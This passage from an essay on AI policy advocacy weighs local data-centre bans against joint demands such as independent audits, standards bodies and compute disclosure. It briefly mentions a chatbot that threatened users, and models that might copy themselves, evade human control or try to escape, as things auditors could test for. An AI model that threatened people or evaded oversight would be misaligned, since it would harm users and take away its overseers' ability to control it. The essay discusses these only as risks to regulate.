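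Enough local bans would affect frontier AI development. A company with sites for ten data centres could probably replace one if it lost it, but if it lost six, it might have to wait years for power and permits elsewhere. The billions of dollars of stalled projects suggest that opposition is becoming expensive for companies, though they can also build abroad. An extinction campaigner who supports a local ban should therefore do so because the residents' complaint is a good one, and should tell the residents that stopping frontier AI training would take a national or international rule.

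### Demands that serve both sides

Some demands would do more for both groups. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan (2023), two AI researchers who helped to put together the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, argue in their TIME essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future harms have common causes. One is that developers don't know how to make an AI system reliably do what they intend. For example, an American health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm measured need by past spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so it underestimated how ill they were. A much more capable system that pursued the wrong goal could do far more damage.

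The other cause is that competition rewards companies for releasing systems early, while few people can hold them to account. Microsoft rushed out a chatbot that threatened users. To be more efficient, the Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to accuse families of fraud, and its demands for repayment pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to make companies give more and more control to systems they have not properly tested.

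Problems with a common cause may still need different remedies. The health system could fix its algorithm by measuring illness instead of spending, but that wouldn't help anyone control a superintelligence. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk, and their case for combining the two is stronger for accountability than for technical fixes. They propose independent audits of AI companies, a standards body to set safety requirements, and public agencies to enforce them. Auditors found the bias in face recognition, and they could also test whether a model can copy itself or evade human control.

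Unlike a local ban, an audit requirement would still apply if the company moved its computers to another county. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, after California and New York passed weaker laws. Such laws do not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and a campaigner who thinks it cannot be built safely will regard an audit as far too little. But an auditor's report that a model had tried to escape would be very useful to someone arguing for a pause.

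The two sides could still disagree about what auditors should test for. Lawmakers could pass an audit law that requires tests only for discrimination, or one that requires tests only for biological weapons and loss of control, which would not help a patient whom an algorithm had ranked too low. A joint campaign would have to agree on both sets of tests before it went to legislators, and refuse to give up one set to get the other.

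Disclosure of computing power is another candidate. Brauner and Chan suggest that governments monitor when companies use very large amounts of it, and for what purpose. A law could require every big data centre to report this together with its use of water and electricity. Residents would learn how the data centre affected their supplies, and regulators would learn when a company had begun to train a new model. Unlike a ban in one county, the law would give each group a reason to defend it if the other lost interest.
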